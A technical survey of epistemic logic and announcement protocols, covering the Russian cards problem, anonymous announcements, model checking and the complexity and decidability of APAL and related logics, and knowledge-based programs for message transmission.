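In 2002 van Ditmarsch conjectured that if two players can exchange their hands safely at all, they can do it in two announcements. This is false for protocols that have to work in every deal. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold four of ten cards and Cath holds the other two. Any two hands on the list of possible hands that Alice announces may share at most one card. If a card, say 7, occurred in only two hands, Cath might hold one other card from each and would then know that Alice did not have 7. So every card has to occur in at least three hands. Three hands that share only card 7 already use up the other nine cards, so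 every card occurs in exactly three hands. The hands would then contain 30 cards in total, counting repeats, but each hand has four cards and 30 is not divisible by 4, so no such list exists. Van Ditmarsch and Soler-Toscano nevertheless found a solution with three announcements.

With four announcements, Alice and Bob can exchange their hands secretly even when Cath holds many more cards. Rajsbaum reports a protocol for deals in which the number of Cath's cards is roughly the square of the number of Alice's. A weaker goal can make the messages much shorter. In the original deal, a single bit is enough if Bob only has to learn one of Alice's cards and Alice need not know which.

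Most of these results are proofs about infinite families of deals, and a program that checks one model at a time cannot replace such proofs. *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems* (2021) partly overcomes this limitation by handling an announcement for decks of every size divisible by three, where Alice has three cards, Cath has one and Bob has the rest.

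### Messages without a signature

The announcement "Alice or Bob holds 012" failed because everybody knew that Alice had made it. She could instead write it on a blackboard without signing it. *Anonymous Public Announcements* (Ågotnes, Galimullin and colleagues, 2025) models such messages as falling between an outsider's announcement of φ and Alice's announcement of K_a φ. The readers learn that somebody in the group knows φ, but each reader can rule out only themselves as the writer.

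By this definition, Alice's message works if it is unsigned. Alice could have written it if she has 012, and Bob could have written it if he has 012. Cath, who has card 6, therefore considers both 012 | 345 | 6 and 345 | 012 | 6 possible. Bob knows that he did not write it, so he learns Alice's hand. He must also leave his reply about Cath's card unsigned, because a signature would show that he was not the first writer.

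This method hides Alice's cards from Cath, but Bob still knows that Alice wrote the message. The 2025 paper is mainly about writers who want to stay anonymous to everyone. At least three people must then be able to write the message, because if only two could, the one who didn't write it would know that the other did.

Three people who share a secret may still be unable to reveal it anonymously. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo all know about a fault at their company, but Ann is not sure that Cleo knows. If Cleo didn't know, Ben would recognise Ann as the author of an anonymous note, so Ann won't risk writing one. Ben and Cleo know about Ann's doubt, so if Cleo wrote a note, Ben would rule out Ann and conclude that Cleo had written it. Cleo therefore won't write one either. Ben is then the only possible author, so a note would identify him too.

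A message φ is safe in this sense if at least three people know that φ is both true and safe. This definition is circular, like that of common knowledge, and logicians make it precise in the same way, by taking the largest set S of states such that in every state of S, at least three agents know that φ is true and that the actual state is in S. This is weaker than requiring common knowledge among three fixed people, because the three may differ from state to state. In an example with four agents, agent a knows that the message is safe but not whether the other two possible writers are b and c or b and d.

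The paper proves that announcing φ anonymously, when everyone knows the writer intends to stay anonymous, has the same effect as publicly announcing that φ is safe. In the card problem, too, Cath may assume that Alice would not have spoken unless doing so was safe, and van Ditmarsch's definition makes this assumption part of the message.

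## How does a program search for a protocol when the starting situation is given?

A model checker can search for messages once the designer has described the starting situation as a finite model. It takes as input the model, the actual state and a formula such as ⟨!⟩φ. To answer yes, it must find a set of states for which removing all the others makes φ true at the actual state. The designer can then write the message from this set. Two messages that leave the same states have the same effect, so the program can search through sets of states instead of the infinitely many formulas. A model with n states has only 2^(n−1) sets that include the actual one.

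The idea of using a model checker as a planner is older than APAL. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals* uses model checking in a logic of knowledge, time and ability to work out how a group can cooperate to bring about a knowledge goal. In the announcement logics, the group can act only by making announcements.

### Searching among positive announcements

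Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give an algorithm for APAL+, in which the quantifier ⟨+⟩ covers only positive announcements. It takes the formula apart from the outside in. For a fact, it looks up whether the fact is true in the current state. For K_a φ, it checks φ in every state that a cannot tell apart from the current one. When it meets ⟨+⟩φ, it does the following:

1. Compute the largest refinement relation between the model and itself, which lists every pair of states (x, y) such that y is a refinement of x.
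2. Choose a set of states that contains the current state and is closed under this relation, so that whenever x is in the set, all its refinements are too.
3. Delete all other states.
4. Check φ at the current state of the smaller model, using the same algorithm.

By the closure theorem, the sets allowed in step 2 are exactly those that can remain after a positive announcement. One successful choice is enough for ⟨+⟩φ, but every choice has to succeed for [+]φ, which means "φ holds after every positive announcement". An algorithm that can make both kinds of choice is called alternating. A real computer has to try the choices one at a time.

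Step 1 starts with all pairs of states and deletes those whose facts differ. It then deletes every pair (x, y) that violates the "back" condition, which happens when some agent considers a state possible in y that is not paired with any state she considers possible in x. It repeats this test because each deletion can cause other pairs to fail. With n states there are n² pairs, so the process ends after at most n² rounds, and each round takes polynomial time.

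In the prize jury example, the actual state is "won, no tip" and the goal is for Bill to know that Anne does not know she has won. The three states form nine ordered pairs, and the program deletes the four that combine a winning state with the losing one. It then deletes ("won, tip", "won, no tip"), because in "won, no tip" Anne considers it possible that she has lost, and in "won, tip" she does not. This leaves each state paired with itself, and the pair ("won, no tip", "won, tip").

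Any closed set that contains "won, no tip" must therefore also contain "won, tip". The only candidates left are the set of the two winning states and the whole model. The goal is false in both, so the program returns no.

If the formula contains two quantifiers in a row, as in ⟨+⟩⟨+⟩φ, the program has to recompute the relation after the first deletion. It can find the pair of positive messages in the nine-state example this way.

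### Other kinds of message

For other logics, only the choice of sets changes. The table shows the rule for each logic and what it means in the jury example.

| Who may say what | States that must stay or go together | Sets to try | Can the message achieve the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, anything true (APAL) | exact duplicates | 4 | yes |
| Anyone, positive (APAL+) | a state's refinements must stay if it stays | 2 | no |
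| Anyone, facts only (BAPAL) | states with the same facts | 2 | no |
| Anne, what she knows (GAL) | states Anne cannot tell apart | 2 | yes |
| Bill, what he knows (GAL) | states Bill cannot tell apart | 2 | no |

In both successful cases the program keeps "won, no tip" and "lost, no tip". Anne can achieve this by saying that she does not know she has won.

For APAL and GAL, the program first has to merge states that satisfy the same formulas. *Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Coalition Announcement Logic* (Alechina, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard method for this. It groups the states by which facts hold in them, then splits a group whenever an agent's links lead to a given group from some of its states but not others. When no group can be split further, each one becomes a single state. The merging also takes only polynomial time.

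If several agents speak, each chooses a set of states, and only the states that belong to every chosen set remain. In coalition announcement logic, the program must also test each choice by the coalition against every choice the other agents could make.

### From a set of states to a sentence

For positive announcements, the program can build the message from formulas recorded during the deletions in step 1. Whenever it deletes a pair (x, y), it can record a positive formula that is true in x and false in y. If x and y differ in their facts, the formula is a fact or a negated fact. Otherwise it has the form K_a (φ_1 ∨ … ∨ φ_n), where the φ_i are formulas recorded for pairs deleted earlier. In the jury example, this produces K_a p, "Anne knows that she has won", which is true in "won, tip" and false in "won, no tip". The proof of the closure theorem shows how to combine such formulas into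 one that describes the whole set.

For an arbitrary set of states, the program describes each state to be kept and joins the descriptions with "or". The first description of a state lists which facts are true and false there. The next adds which states each agent considers possible there, and that she knows one of them is actual, using the first descriptions to refer to those states. Further rounds repeat this with the latest descriptions.

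In the jury example, one round is enough. The resulting message says that either Anne has won, she considers both results possible, and Bill knows that she has won; or Anne has lost, she considers both results possible, and Bill knows that she has lost. The shorter message "Anne does not know that she has won" has the same effect, but the program will not find it by itself.

The descriptions can become extremely long. The two-bidder example has nine states, and each bidder considers three of them possible. For each bidder, a new description mentions each of those three states twice, so it contains twelve descriptions from the previous round. The construction in Galimullin and colleagues runs for as many rounds as there are states, so a complete description would contain 12^9 copies of the original lists of facts, which is over five billion.

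The bidders need none of this, because the two amounts already identify the state. A program should stop as soon as its descriptions distinguish all the states. It can also save space by naming each description and using the name in later ones, so that nine rounds need only 81 further definitions. This solves the storage problem, but the people who have to say or check the message still need a short sentence.

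### What the search costs in the worst case

Model checking is PSPACE-complete for APAL, GAL and APAL+. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove this for APAL+ by adapting an earlier proof for GAL. Polynomial memory is enough because the program can test one set at a time and reuse the memory for the next. It must store one set for each level of nested quantifiers, but the number of levels cannot exceed the formula's length. The running time can still be exponential, because there may be exponentially many sets to test.

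The problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, because the standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, can be translated into it. One such formula is ∀x ∃y (x ≠ y), which means "for every truth value of x there is a truth value of y that differs from it".

The model has two states for each variable, one for "true" and one for "false", plus the actual state. There is a single agent, who cannot tell any of the states apart, and each state has a fact that is true only there. A message gives x the value "true" by deleting the state for "x is false". So x has a value when exactly one of its two states remains, and it is true if the agent still considers the "true" state possible. The example becomes:

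[+](if x has a value and y does not, then ⟨+⟩(x and y both have values, and these differ))

The conditions ensure that each message fixes the value of one variable without fixing the later ones. The translation is not much longer than the original formula, so a fast model checker for APAL+ would also quickly decide every quantified Boolean formula.

Restricting the search to positive messages does not lower its worst-case complexity. In the model used for the proof, a different set of facts is true in each state, so positive and even Boolean messages can do everything that unrestricted ones can. The same proof therefore works for BAPAL. The restriction may still shorten the search in particular models. In the jury example, it halves the number of sets.

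The proof needs quantifiers that alternate between "every" and "some", but a designer often asks only whether some announcement achieves a quantifier-free goal. This problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because a program can check in polynomial time that the logic allows a proposed set and that the set achieves the goal. It is NP-hard because a single message can set all the variables at once, and finding suitable values is the satisfiability problem for ordinary Boolean formulas.

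If the goal is positive, the program doesn't need to search. Alechina and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for this case in GAL and CAL. It tests only the set of states that remains when all members of the group say everything they know.

### When the model is too large to list

These complexity bounds are relative to the size of the model, which can itself be large. A situation with n independent facts has 2^n states. The Russian cards model has only 140 states, but it would have 3,150 if Alice and Bob held four cards each and Cath held two.

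Jan van Eijck's DEMO, a model checker for dynamic epistemic logic, works with an explicit list of states. SMCDEL, a symbolic model checker for the same logic, instead takes a list of basic facts, a Boolean formula, called the state law, that defines which combinations of these facts are possible, and a list of the facts each agent observes. An agent cannot distinguish two states if every fact she observes has the same truth value in both.

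The two diaries are easy to describe in this way. The facts are p (Anne is free) and q (Bill is free), every combination is possible, Anne observes p and Bill observes q. When somebody announces "p or q", SMCDEL adds it to the state law. To find out where K_a q is now true, it replaces "Anne knows" with "for every value of the facts Anne does not observe":

for both values of q: if p or q is true, then q is true.

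This simplifies to ¬p, a formula about facts alone, so after the announcement Anne knows that Bill is free exactly if she is not free herself.

The jury example needs an extra fact t, "the juror gave Anne a tip", because a state in this representation is just a combination of facts. The state law is "if t, then p", Anne observes t, and Bill observes p. This gives the same three states and links as before. But a designer searching for verifiable messages in a symbolic model has to exclude messages that mention such auxiliary facts, since nobody can verify ¬t.

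SMCDEL stores Boolean formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is like a flow chart that tests one fact at a time, in a fixed order, and stores repeated parts only once. It is often small even if the formula is true in a huge number of states. *Exploiting Asymmetry in Logic Puzzles* (2023), by Miedema and Gattinger, adds a variant of BDDs to SMCDEL that leaves out facts that must be false, whereas ordinary BDDs leave out facts that do not matter. Many facts about a card deal are false. With seven cards and three players, there are 21 facts of the form "this player holds this card", and only seven are true in any deal.

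How much these compact representations help is the subject of Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*. They compare lists of states, symbolic structures with BDDs, and "mental programs", which are instructions for turning a state into one that the agent considers possible. Anne's program in the diary example is "set q to true or to false". The comparison consists of proofs rather than timings. These are the results for arbitrary relations between states:

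| What the formula may contain | List of states | BDDs | Mental programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| knowledge | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| knowledge and public announcements | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| also private messages and changes of fact | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The list of states appears to have the lowest complexity only because complexity is measured against the length of the input, and the list can be exponentially longer than the other two. An algorithm that is polynomial in the length of the list may be exponential in the number of facts. Behnke and colleagues therefore advise designers to write a system directly in a compact form and never produce the list. They also mention earlier benchmarks in which symbolic structures outperformed lists.

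BDDs can be large. For the formula (p_1 ∧ p_{n+1}) ∨ … ∨ (p_n ∧ p_{2n}), with the facts in numerical order, the diagram needs 2^(n+1) nodes, which is more than two million for 40 facts. SMCDEL has to build this diagram if somebody announces the formula, so it can need exponential memory. Behnke and colleagues give another algorithm that keeps the announcements in a list and goes through the combinations of facts one by one, checking whether each would have survived the announcements. This algorithm needs only polynomial memory but can take exponential time.

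Neither compact form is always better. Behnke and colleagues prove that any translation from mental programs to BDDs makes some programs exponentially longer, and they conjecture that the same is true in the other direction.

### Tools that search and tools that only check

SMCDEL's formulas have no quantifier over announcements, and neither do those in the 2025 comparison. The designer has to supply the message, and the program checks what it achieves. Adding a search would take a lot of computation, because ten independent facts give 1,024 states and therefore 2^1023 sets to choose from. Alechina and colleagues list DEMO, MCMAS and MCK among the tools for verifying given properties; the last two handle knowledge over time. They report that Hagland used DEMO in 2018 to look for group strategies in the Russian cards problem, but in 2021 they knew of no general model checker for GAL or CAL.

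They therefore present their own, MCCAL, which does search for announcements. Their main example has four houses, a, b, c and d, in a circle around a park. Each household knows whether it and its next-door neighbours are at home, but not whether the household opposite is. The households want to publish that exactly two houses are occupied. Burglars will read what they publish, so it must not reveal whether any particular house is occupied. In the actual state, b and d are at home.

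The model has 16 states. The average running times were:

| Question | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Does this particular announcement by all four achieve the goal? | yes | 4 milliseconds |
| Is there an announcement by a and b that achieves it? | yes | 0.5 seconds |
| Can a and b achieve it whatever the others announce? | no | 3.5 seconds |
| Is there an announcement by all four that achieves it? | yes | 41 seconds |

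Finding an announcement for all four households took about ten thousand times as long as checking one. Each household can distinguish eight sets of two states. Its announcement must include the set that contains the actual state and may include any of the other seven, so it has 2^7 = 128 possible announcements. Four households have about 268 million combinations, although these produce at most 32,768 different sets of states. MCCAL is an unoptimised proof of concept that computes all the options before testing them. A better program would be faster, but the number of options grows exponentially with the number of sets an agent can distinguish.

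For households a and b, MCCAL returned a set of two states, one where b and d are at home and one where a and c are. This corresponds to a and b each saying, "Both of my next-door neighbours are in the opposite situation to mine." The announcement that Alechina and colleagues wrote by hand for the same households leaves four states, so it reveals less. The published algorithm starts with the most informative announcement and stops at the first success. A designer who wants to reveal as little as possible should have it return all the successful sets and choose among the largest. Alechina and colleagues describe returning all the sets as an easy change.

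The algorithm also prints a set for every other state in which the goal is achievable. The agents may be unable to use these sets together as a protocol, just as Alice could not tell whether to name Pat or Quinn. For a single speaker, the designer can prevent this by asking for ⟨a⟩K_a φ instead of ⟨a⟩φ.

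## Can a program decide whether a protocol exists from the specification alone?

A model checker gives an answer for one starting situation, which the designer has to describe as a model. But a protocol is usually meant for many situations, and the designer may know only that they all meet certain assumptions. Let α be a formula that states the assumptions and γ the goal, neither containing a quantifier over announcements. The designer can then ask two questions without describing a model:

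- Is α ∧ ⟨!⟩γ satisfiable? In other words, is there at least one starting situation that meets the assumptions and in which some announcement achieves the goal?
- Is α → ⟨!⟩γ valid, meaning true in every state of every model? In other words, does some announcement achieve the goal in every starting situation that meets the assumptions?

The answers to the two questions can differ. Suppose we assume that Bill knows q and Anne does not, and the goal is for Anne to know q without Bill knowing that she does. The message "p or q" achieves this goal in the diary example, so the answer to the first question is yes. But the assumptions can also hold in a model where q is the only fact, and no message achieves the goal there, so the answer to the second question is no.

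A designer usually needs to answer the second question. A program that decides satisfiability can answer both, because α → ⟨!⟩γ is valid exactly when α ∧ ¬⟨!⟩γ is unsatisfiable. Any state that satisfies α ∧ ¬⟨!⟩γ is a counterexample to the specification, since the assumptions hold there but no announcement achieves the goal.

### Two easy cases

The first question requires no search for a message. Let r be a fact that occurs in neither α nor γ. Then α ∧ ⟨!⟩γ is satisfiable if and only if α ∧ ⟨r⟩γ is. Suppose that announcing ψ achieves γ in some model where α is true. We can change the model so that r is true in exactly the states where ψ is true, without affecting α or γ, since neither contains r. Announcing r then leaves the same states as announcing ψ did. The converse holds because r is itself a possible announcement. The new formula has no quantifier. Ågotnes and colleagues report that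 satisfiability for such formulas is PSPACE-complete with several agents and NP-complete with one.

However, a positive answer is weak evidence that a usable protocol exists. Since r is both a Boolean and a positive announcement, the answer is the same whether the designer permits Boolean or positive announcements. The argument turns the message's content into a basic fact that perhaps nobody can check, as we did with the juror's tip to Anne.

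The second question is easy when the goal γ is positive, because ⟨!⟩γ is then equivalent to γ°, which is γ with every K erased. So α → ⟨!⟩γ is valid exactly when α → γ° is, and α → γ° has no quantifier either. Specifications with ignorance conditions are the difficult ones.

### A formula that forces a grid

Ågotnes and colleagues prove that no program can decide satisfiability for all formulas of APAL, GAL or CAL when there are two or more agents. With only one agent, a program can, because every formula is equivalent to one without quantifiers.

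The proof uses a tiling problem. A tile is a square with a colour on each side. We have a finite set of tile types and unlimited copies of each, and we may not rotate them. The problem is to decide whether the tiles can cover a grid that extends forever to the right and upwards from a corner, so that touching sides always have the same colour. Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no program can answer this kind of question for every set of tiles. Ågotnes and colleagues show how to write, for each set of tiles, a formula that is satisfiable if and only if the tiles can cover the grid. A program that decided satisfiability would therefore also solve the tiling problem.

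The epistemic model represents each square of the grid by five states, one for its centre and one for each of its four sides. One of the two agents, the square agent, cannot tell apart the five states of the same square. The other, the edge agent, cannot tell apart two sides that touch, such as the right side of one square and the left side of the next, and she cannot tell the centres apart. Colours are facts, and if the edge agent knows the colour in every state, touching sides must have the same colour. The four card suits also mark the centres in a repeating pattern, in which every heart square has a club square to its right and a spade square above it.

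A formula without quantifiers can express these local rules, but it cannot ensure that the squares form a grid, where going right, up, left and down leads back to the starting square. The rules also allow a branching structure in which this path leads to a new square each time, and such a structure may exist even if the tiles can't cover the grid.

Quantified announcements rule this out. The formula requires that after every announcement, if we start at a heart centre and can still go right, up, left and down, we find a heart centre in the square we reach. Suppose the path ended in a different square, and some formula φ were true at the starting centre but false at every heart centre in that square. Somebody could then announce "if this is a heart centre, φ is true". This message keeps the starting centre and all the sides, because the sides are not heart centres, but it deletes every heart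 centre in the final square, which makes the requirement false. So for any chosen depth of nested K's, the final square has a heart centre that agrees with the starting one on all formulas up to that depth. This approximate agreement is enough to tile larger and larger parts of the grid, and from these tilings we can build a tiling of the whole grid.

A second quantified requirement makes the local rules apply to every square. Without it, the rules hold only for squares whose centres the edge agent considers possible. It requires that after every announcement, if the edge agent, at a heart centre, considers no club centre possible, then the square to the right has no club centre. By the same argument as before, the club centre to the right must match one that she considers possible, so the rules apply there too.

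For GAL the quantifiers range only over what a single agent can announce, and for CAL the proof uses the coalition of all agents, which has no opponents. The 2016 version of the paper contained an error in the GAL formula that closes the path. Yuta Asami found the error in 2019, and the 2024 version corrects the formula, so the theorem still holds.

### What a program can still find out

If a set of tiles cannot cover the grid, a program can eventually detect this by reaching a finite part that the tiles cannot cover, but no program can confirm every set that does cover the grid. Satisfiability is at least as hard, so no program can confirm every satisfiable formula, even with unlimited time. For a designer, this means that no program is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists.

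A program can, however, find every finite counterexample by listing the finite models in order of size and running a model checker on each. Some satisfiable formulas of APAL, GAL and CAL must therefore be true only in infinite models, because otherwise this search would confirm every satisfiable formula. A designer who cares only about finite starting situations can use this method, which eventually finds any failure but never stops if there is none.

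The opposite task is to confirm every valid specification. Ågotnes and colleagues conclude that a program can do this for APAL, because APAL has a complete proof system. But in the only such system known, proving that φ holds after every announcement requires infinitely many separate proofs, one for each announcement, which a program cannot carry out. Balbiani and colleagues had proposed a rule that required a proof for only one fresh fact. Baltag, Özgün and Vargas Sandoval recount in *Arbitrary Public Announcement Logic with Memory* that Louwe Kuijer later found a counterexample to this rule. A fresh fact can stand for any message when the rest of the formula has no quantifiers, as in the easy case above. If there are other quantifiers, changing where the fact is true can also change which messages are available to them.

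Baltag and colleagues attribute the problem to a lack of memory. When an announcement deletes states, it may remove the only difference between two remaining states, and later messages can then no longer separate them. Their logic records the initial situation, so a message can still refer to what was true before anybody spoke. This makes the fresh-fact rule sound and allows a program to list all valid formulas. With memory, a coalition's plan that works against every later reply also works against simultaneous announcements, which is not always true in CAL.

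Designers often want to include common knowledge in a specification, as in the safety condition for the Russian cards problem. Without an operator for it, a formula can state common knowledge only up to some finite number of K's. Galimullin and Kuijer (2023), in *Satisfiability of Arbitrary Public Announcement Logic with Common Knowledge is Σ¹₁-hard*, prove that adding this operator makes the problem harder, because no program can then list all the satisfiable formulas or all the valid ones. Their proof uses a harder tiling problem, in which one tile must also appear infinitely often in the first column, and it works for APAL, GAL and CAL. For the logics without common knowledge, they describe the existence of a finite proof system as one of the most pressing open problems in the area.

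### Messages about facts and the infinite lottery

*Satisfiability of Quantified Boolean announcements* (van Ditmarsch, French and Galimullin, 2022) proves that satisfiability is decidable for BAPAL, a logic that quantifies only over Boolean announcements, even though some satisfiable BAPAL formulas are true only in infinite models.

The fresh-fact rule is sound for BAPAL, and BAPAL has a finite proof system. Decidability would therefore have a short proof if every satisfiable formula had a finite model. In that case, a program could alternate between searching for a proof of ¬φ and searching for a finite model of φ, and one search would have to succeed.

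A lottery shows why this does not work. Suppose there are infinitely many tickets, of which at most one has won, and Bill knows nothing about the result. For each ticket there is a fact "this ticket has won". If ticket 5 has won, the message "ticket 5 has won" lets Bill know that there is a winner. If no ticket has won, no message about facts can let him know this, because each message mentions only finitely many tickets and any of the others could still have won. In a lottery with n tickets, somebody could simply list them all and say that none has won. So the following two conditions can both hold only if there are infinitely many tickets:

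- Whenever there is a winner, some Boolean announcement lets Bill know that there is one.
- No Boolean announcement lets Bill know that there is no winner.

To write these conditions as a formula, we must express "there is a winner". This can't be a basic fact, because somebody could then announce its negation. The paper's formula instead uses a second agent, Anne. Each state that Bill considers possible has an extra state that Anne cannot tell apart from it, in which a fact y is true if there is a winner and false otherwise. "There is a winner" then becomes a statement about what Anne considers possible, which Boolean messages cannot express. The formula also has a clause that disregards messages that delete the extra states.

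If announcements are unrestricted, the formula is not satisfiable, because somebody could announce what Anne considers possible, and Bill would then know that there is no winner. A designer who permits only messages about facts therefore has to consider infinite situations that would not be counterexamples if messages about knowledge were allowed.

The decision procedure represents an infinite model by a finite pseudo-model. For the lottery, the pseudo-model needs only one state for "winner" and one for "no winner", plus Anne's extra states. It also lists the sets of states that can remain after a Boolean message. A message can leave only "winner", or both states, but not only "no winner". If two sets are on the list, so are their union and intersection, but the complement of a set may be missing. For example, "Ticket 5 has won" leaves only "winner", but its negation leaves "no winner" and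 all the cases in which another ticket has won.

For a given formula φ, the program works as follows:

1. It lists all pseudo-models for φ. Each state in a pseudo-model is a set of subformulas of φ and their negations, which are meant to be true there, together with marks that show which messages the state survives.
2. It checks whether each pseudo-model is consistent. If a state contains "ψ holds after every Boolean announcement", then ψ must hold after each listed message that the state survives, and if the state does not contain this formula, ψ must fail after one of them.
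3. It answers yes if some consistent pseudo-model has a state that contains φ.

A positive answer is correct because we can expand every consistent pseudo-model into a real model by making infinitely many copies of each state and adding infinitely many new facts. The new facts work like the lottery tickets. Each is true in some copies of the states that remain after a listed message, but false in at least one copy of every state. A negative answer is correct because we can condense any model of φ into a consistent pseudo-model. The program always stops because there are only finitely many pseudo-models to check.

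The program is far too slow to use. If it starts with N relevant subformulas and negations, and φ has one level of quantifiers, it introduces 2^(2^N) marks. For N = 10, this number has 309 digits. Each further level of nested quantifiers adds two more exponentials. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues leave open how much faster a program could be.

Boolean announcements are a special case of positive announcements, which are a special case of all announcements. If some Boolean announcement achieves a quantifier-free goal in every situation that meets the assumptions, the designer has a guarantee for APAL+ and APAL as well as BAPAL. A negative answer for BAPAL does not carry over. In the variant of the jury example where the juror told exactly one person, the positive message "Carla knows whether Anne has won" achieves the goal, but no Boolean message does.

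### Is the logic of positive announcements decidable?

Published statements conflict on whether APAL+ has been shown to be decidable. In *Positive Announcements*, first circulated in 2018, van Ditmarsch and colleagues write that it is decidable. They omit the proof, which they describe as long and technical, and refer to a manuscript of the same year. In a 2020 survey, van Ditmarsch writes that the logic "appears to be decidable (work in progress)". The 2022 paper on BAPAL, which shares two authors with *Positive Announcements*, says that the decidability of APAL+ "remains to be shown". Baltag and colleagues call the result known but give no proof.

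The 2022 statement deserves the most weight because two people who had made the original claim restated it more weakly four years later. None of these works contains a proof, so they do not establish that APAL+ is decidable.

The question matters because *Positive Announcements* concludes from decidability that we can determine whether protocols made up of straightforwardly verifiable information can achieve a particular state of knowledge. This is true for a finite model, because model checking for APAL+ is decidable. If we have only a specification, the conclusion depends on the missing proof.

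APAL+ could be easier to decide than APAL. The tiling proof uses the message "if this is a heart centre, φ is true", where φ describes the centre to a given depth. This description includes which states the agents consider possible, so it contains statements about their ignorance and is not in general positive. Without these messages, the proof no longer shows that the path closes. Ågotnes and colleagues suggest that restricting announcements to positive formulas might give a decidable logic, since positive announcements stay true once made. But another proof of undecidability might not need statements about ignorance. Translating between the two logics cannot settle the question either, because van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that each can express things the other cannot.

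### Restricting knowledge or observations

The table compares these logics with two others that restrict something besides the announcements. "Undecidable" refers to two or more agents.

| Logic | Permitted messages | Model checking on finite models | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| APAL | anything true | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
| GAL | what the members of a group know | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |
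| CAL | what a coalition knows, while the others also speak | in PSPACE | undecidable |
| These three with common knowledge | as above, including statements about common knowledge | decidable | Σ¹₁-hard, so undecidable |
| APAL+ | positive formulas | PSPACE-complete | claimed decidable in 2018, "remains to be shown" in 2022 |
| BAPAL | facts only | PSPACE-complete | decidable |
| APAL with mental programs | anything true | decidable | decidable |
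| Public observation logic | sequences of observations that the states allow | decidable | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Mental programs, which Behnke and colleagues compare with other ways to represent a model, can also replace the agents in the formula. Van Ditmarsch and French explain that this version of APAL keeps arbitrary announcements but restricts what "knows" can mean. Instead of "Anne knows", the designer writes an operator that contains Anne's program. The program fixes the links between states, which leaves far fewer models to consider. The diary example has two facts and four states, and only the choice of actual state remains open. This restriction makes the problem decidable, but it also removes much of the advantage over model checking, because the designer has to specify in advance exactly what each agent can observe.

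In public observation logic, every state has a pattern of observations that may occur there. The patterns are regular expressions, which can describe choices and repetitions. When the agents observe something, they rule out the states whose patterns do not allow it. Ghosh, Ghosh and Schwarzentruber, in *Reasoning about Knowledge on Regular Expressions Is 2EXPTIME-complete*, give the example of a drone near the border between two territories. In its own territory, it expects to see spruces, pines, cedars and firs in a certain order. In the other, it expects larches instead of cedars. As long as it sees only spruces and pines, it cannot tell which territory it is in, but once it sees a cedar, it knows it is in its own.

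A formula of this logic can express that some sequence of observations, of any length, matches a given pattern and leads to the goal. Their 2025 paper proves that satisfiability is decidable and 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow as fast as 2^(2^n), where n is polynomial in the length of the formula. By contrast, Miller and Moss proved in 2005 that public announcement logic becomes undecidable if formulas can refer to repeating an announcement any number of times.

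Every satisfiable formula of public observation logic is true in a model with at most exponentially many states. This bound does not immediately give a decision procedure, because the regular expression attached to a state can be arbitrarily long. Ghosh and colleagues therefore replace the expressions with a finite structure that records how the model changes after each observation.

The expressions are useful to a designer because they are part of the model. A satisfying model therefore includes a rule for which signals may occur in which states, and this rule is part of the protocol. But the rule may depend on differences between states that no agent can detect, and then the agents cannot follow it without outside help.

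## What changes when agents must act on their own knowledge over time?

Agents can follow a protocol on their own only if each always knows what to do next. A second tradition in epistemic logic, which grew out of the study of distributed systems, makes this condition part of the definition of a protocol. It also allows for lost messages and changing facts.

### Runs, local states and protocols

A run is a complete history of a system, with a state for each of the moments 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point is a moment in a run. At every point each agent has a local state, which contains all the information she can act on. She knows φ at a point if φ is true at every point, in this run or any other, where she has the same local state. This is the earlier definition of knowledge with points in place of states.

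An agent's local state can contain more or less of the past. *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2013) distinguishes three versions, in which the agent has only her latest observation, her latest observation and the time, or a complete record of her observations, which is called synchronous perfect recall.

Formulas can now combine K with temporal operators. The formula □φ means that φ is true from now on, and ◇φ means that φ is true now or later. For example, □(K received → ack) means that whenever the agent knows a message has arrived, she acknowledges it.

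A protocol is a function from an agent's local state to her next action. The designer also describes the environment's possible states, what each agent observes in each state, and how actions change the state. The environment and the agents' protocols together generate a set of runs. The protocols realise a specification if it is true at the start of each of these runs.

*Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (van der Meyden and Vardi, 2013) gives the example of an agent who controls a switch but sees only a faulty light. The light is never on when the switch is off, but it may be dark when the switch is on. If she leaves the switch on, a timer may turn it off at any moment. The specification requires her always to know whether the switch is on.

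If the switch starts in the "on" position, she can achieve this by flipping it at every step. The switch is then on at even moments and off at odd ones, so she only has to count. She receives no messages and doesn't need the light, because her knowledge comes from her own protocol. If the switch can start in either position, no protocol works, because the light may be dark at the start, and she won't know why.

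### Sending a bit until the other side has it

Halpern and Moses (2003), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, take up the bit-transmission problem from a textbook that they wrote with Fagin and Vardi. A sender S has a bit, 0 or 1, and wants a receiver R to know it. The line between them may lose any message in either direction. The sender could run this program in every round:

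if K_S K_R(bit), do nothing; otherwise send the bit.

K_R(bit) means that R knows whether the bit is 0 or 1. This is a knowledge-based program, meaning that its tests depend on what the agent running it knows. A computer cannot execute it directly, so an implementation replaces each knowledge test with an ordinary test of the agent's local state that gives the same result at every point that can occur.

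On the lossy line, acknowledgements provide such a test. Suppose R starts sending an acknowledgement in every round once it has received the bit, and never before. The test K_S K_R(bit) then becomes "I have received an acknowledgement", for two reasons:

- If S has received an acknowledgement, then R has the bit in every run that S considers possible. So S knows that R knows the bit.
- If S has received none, the line may have lost everything that S sent. In that run R does not know the bit, so S does not know that R knows it.

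If the designer leaves out the runs in which messages get lost, the second step fails and S stops too early.

The receiver, R, has to keep acknowledging forever. S stops sending once it has an acknowledgement, but R cannot distinguish this from a line that loses all of S's messages. R therefore never knows that its acknowledgement arrived, which is the same difficulty as with the dinner e-mails.

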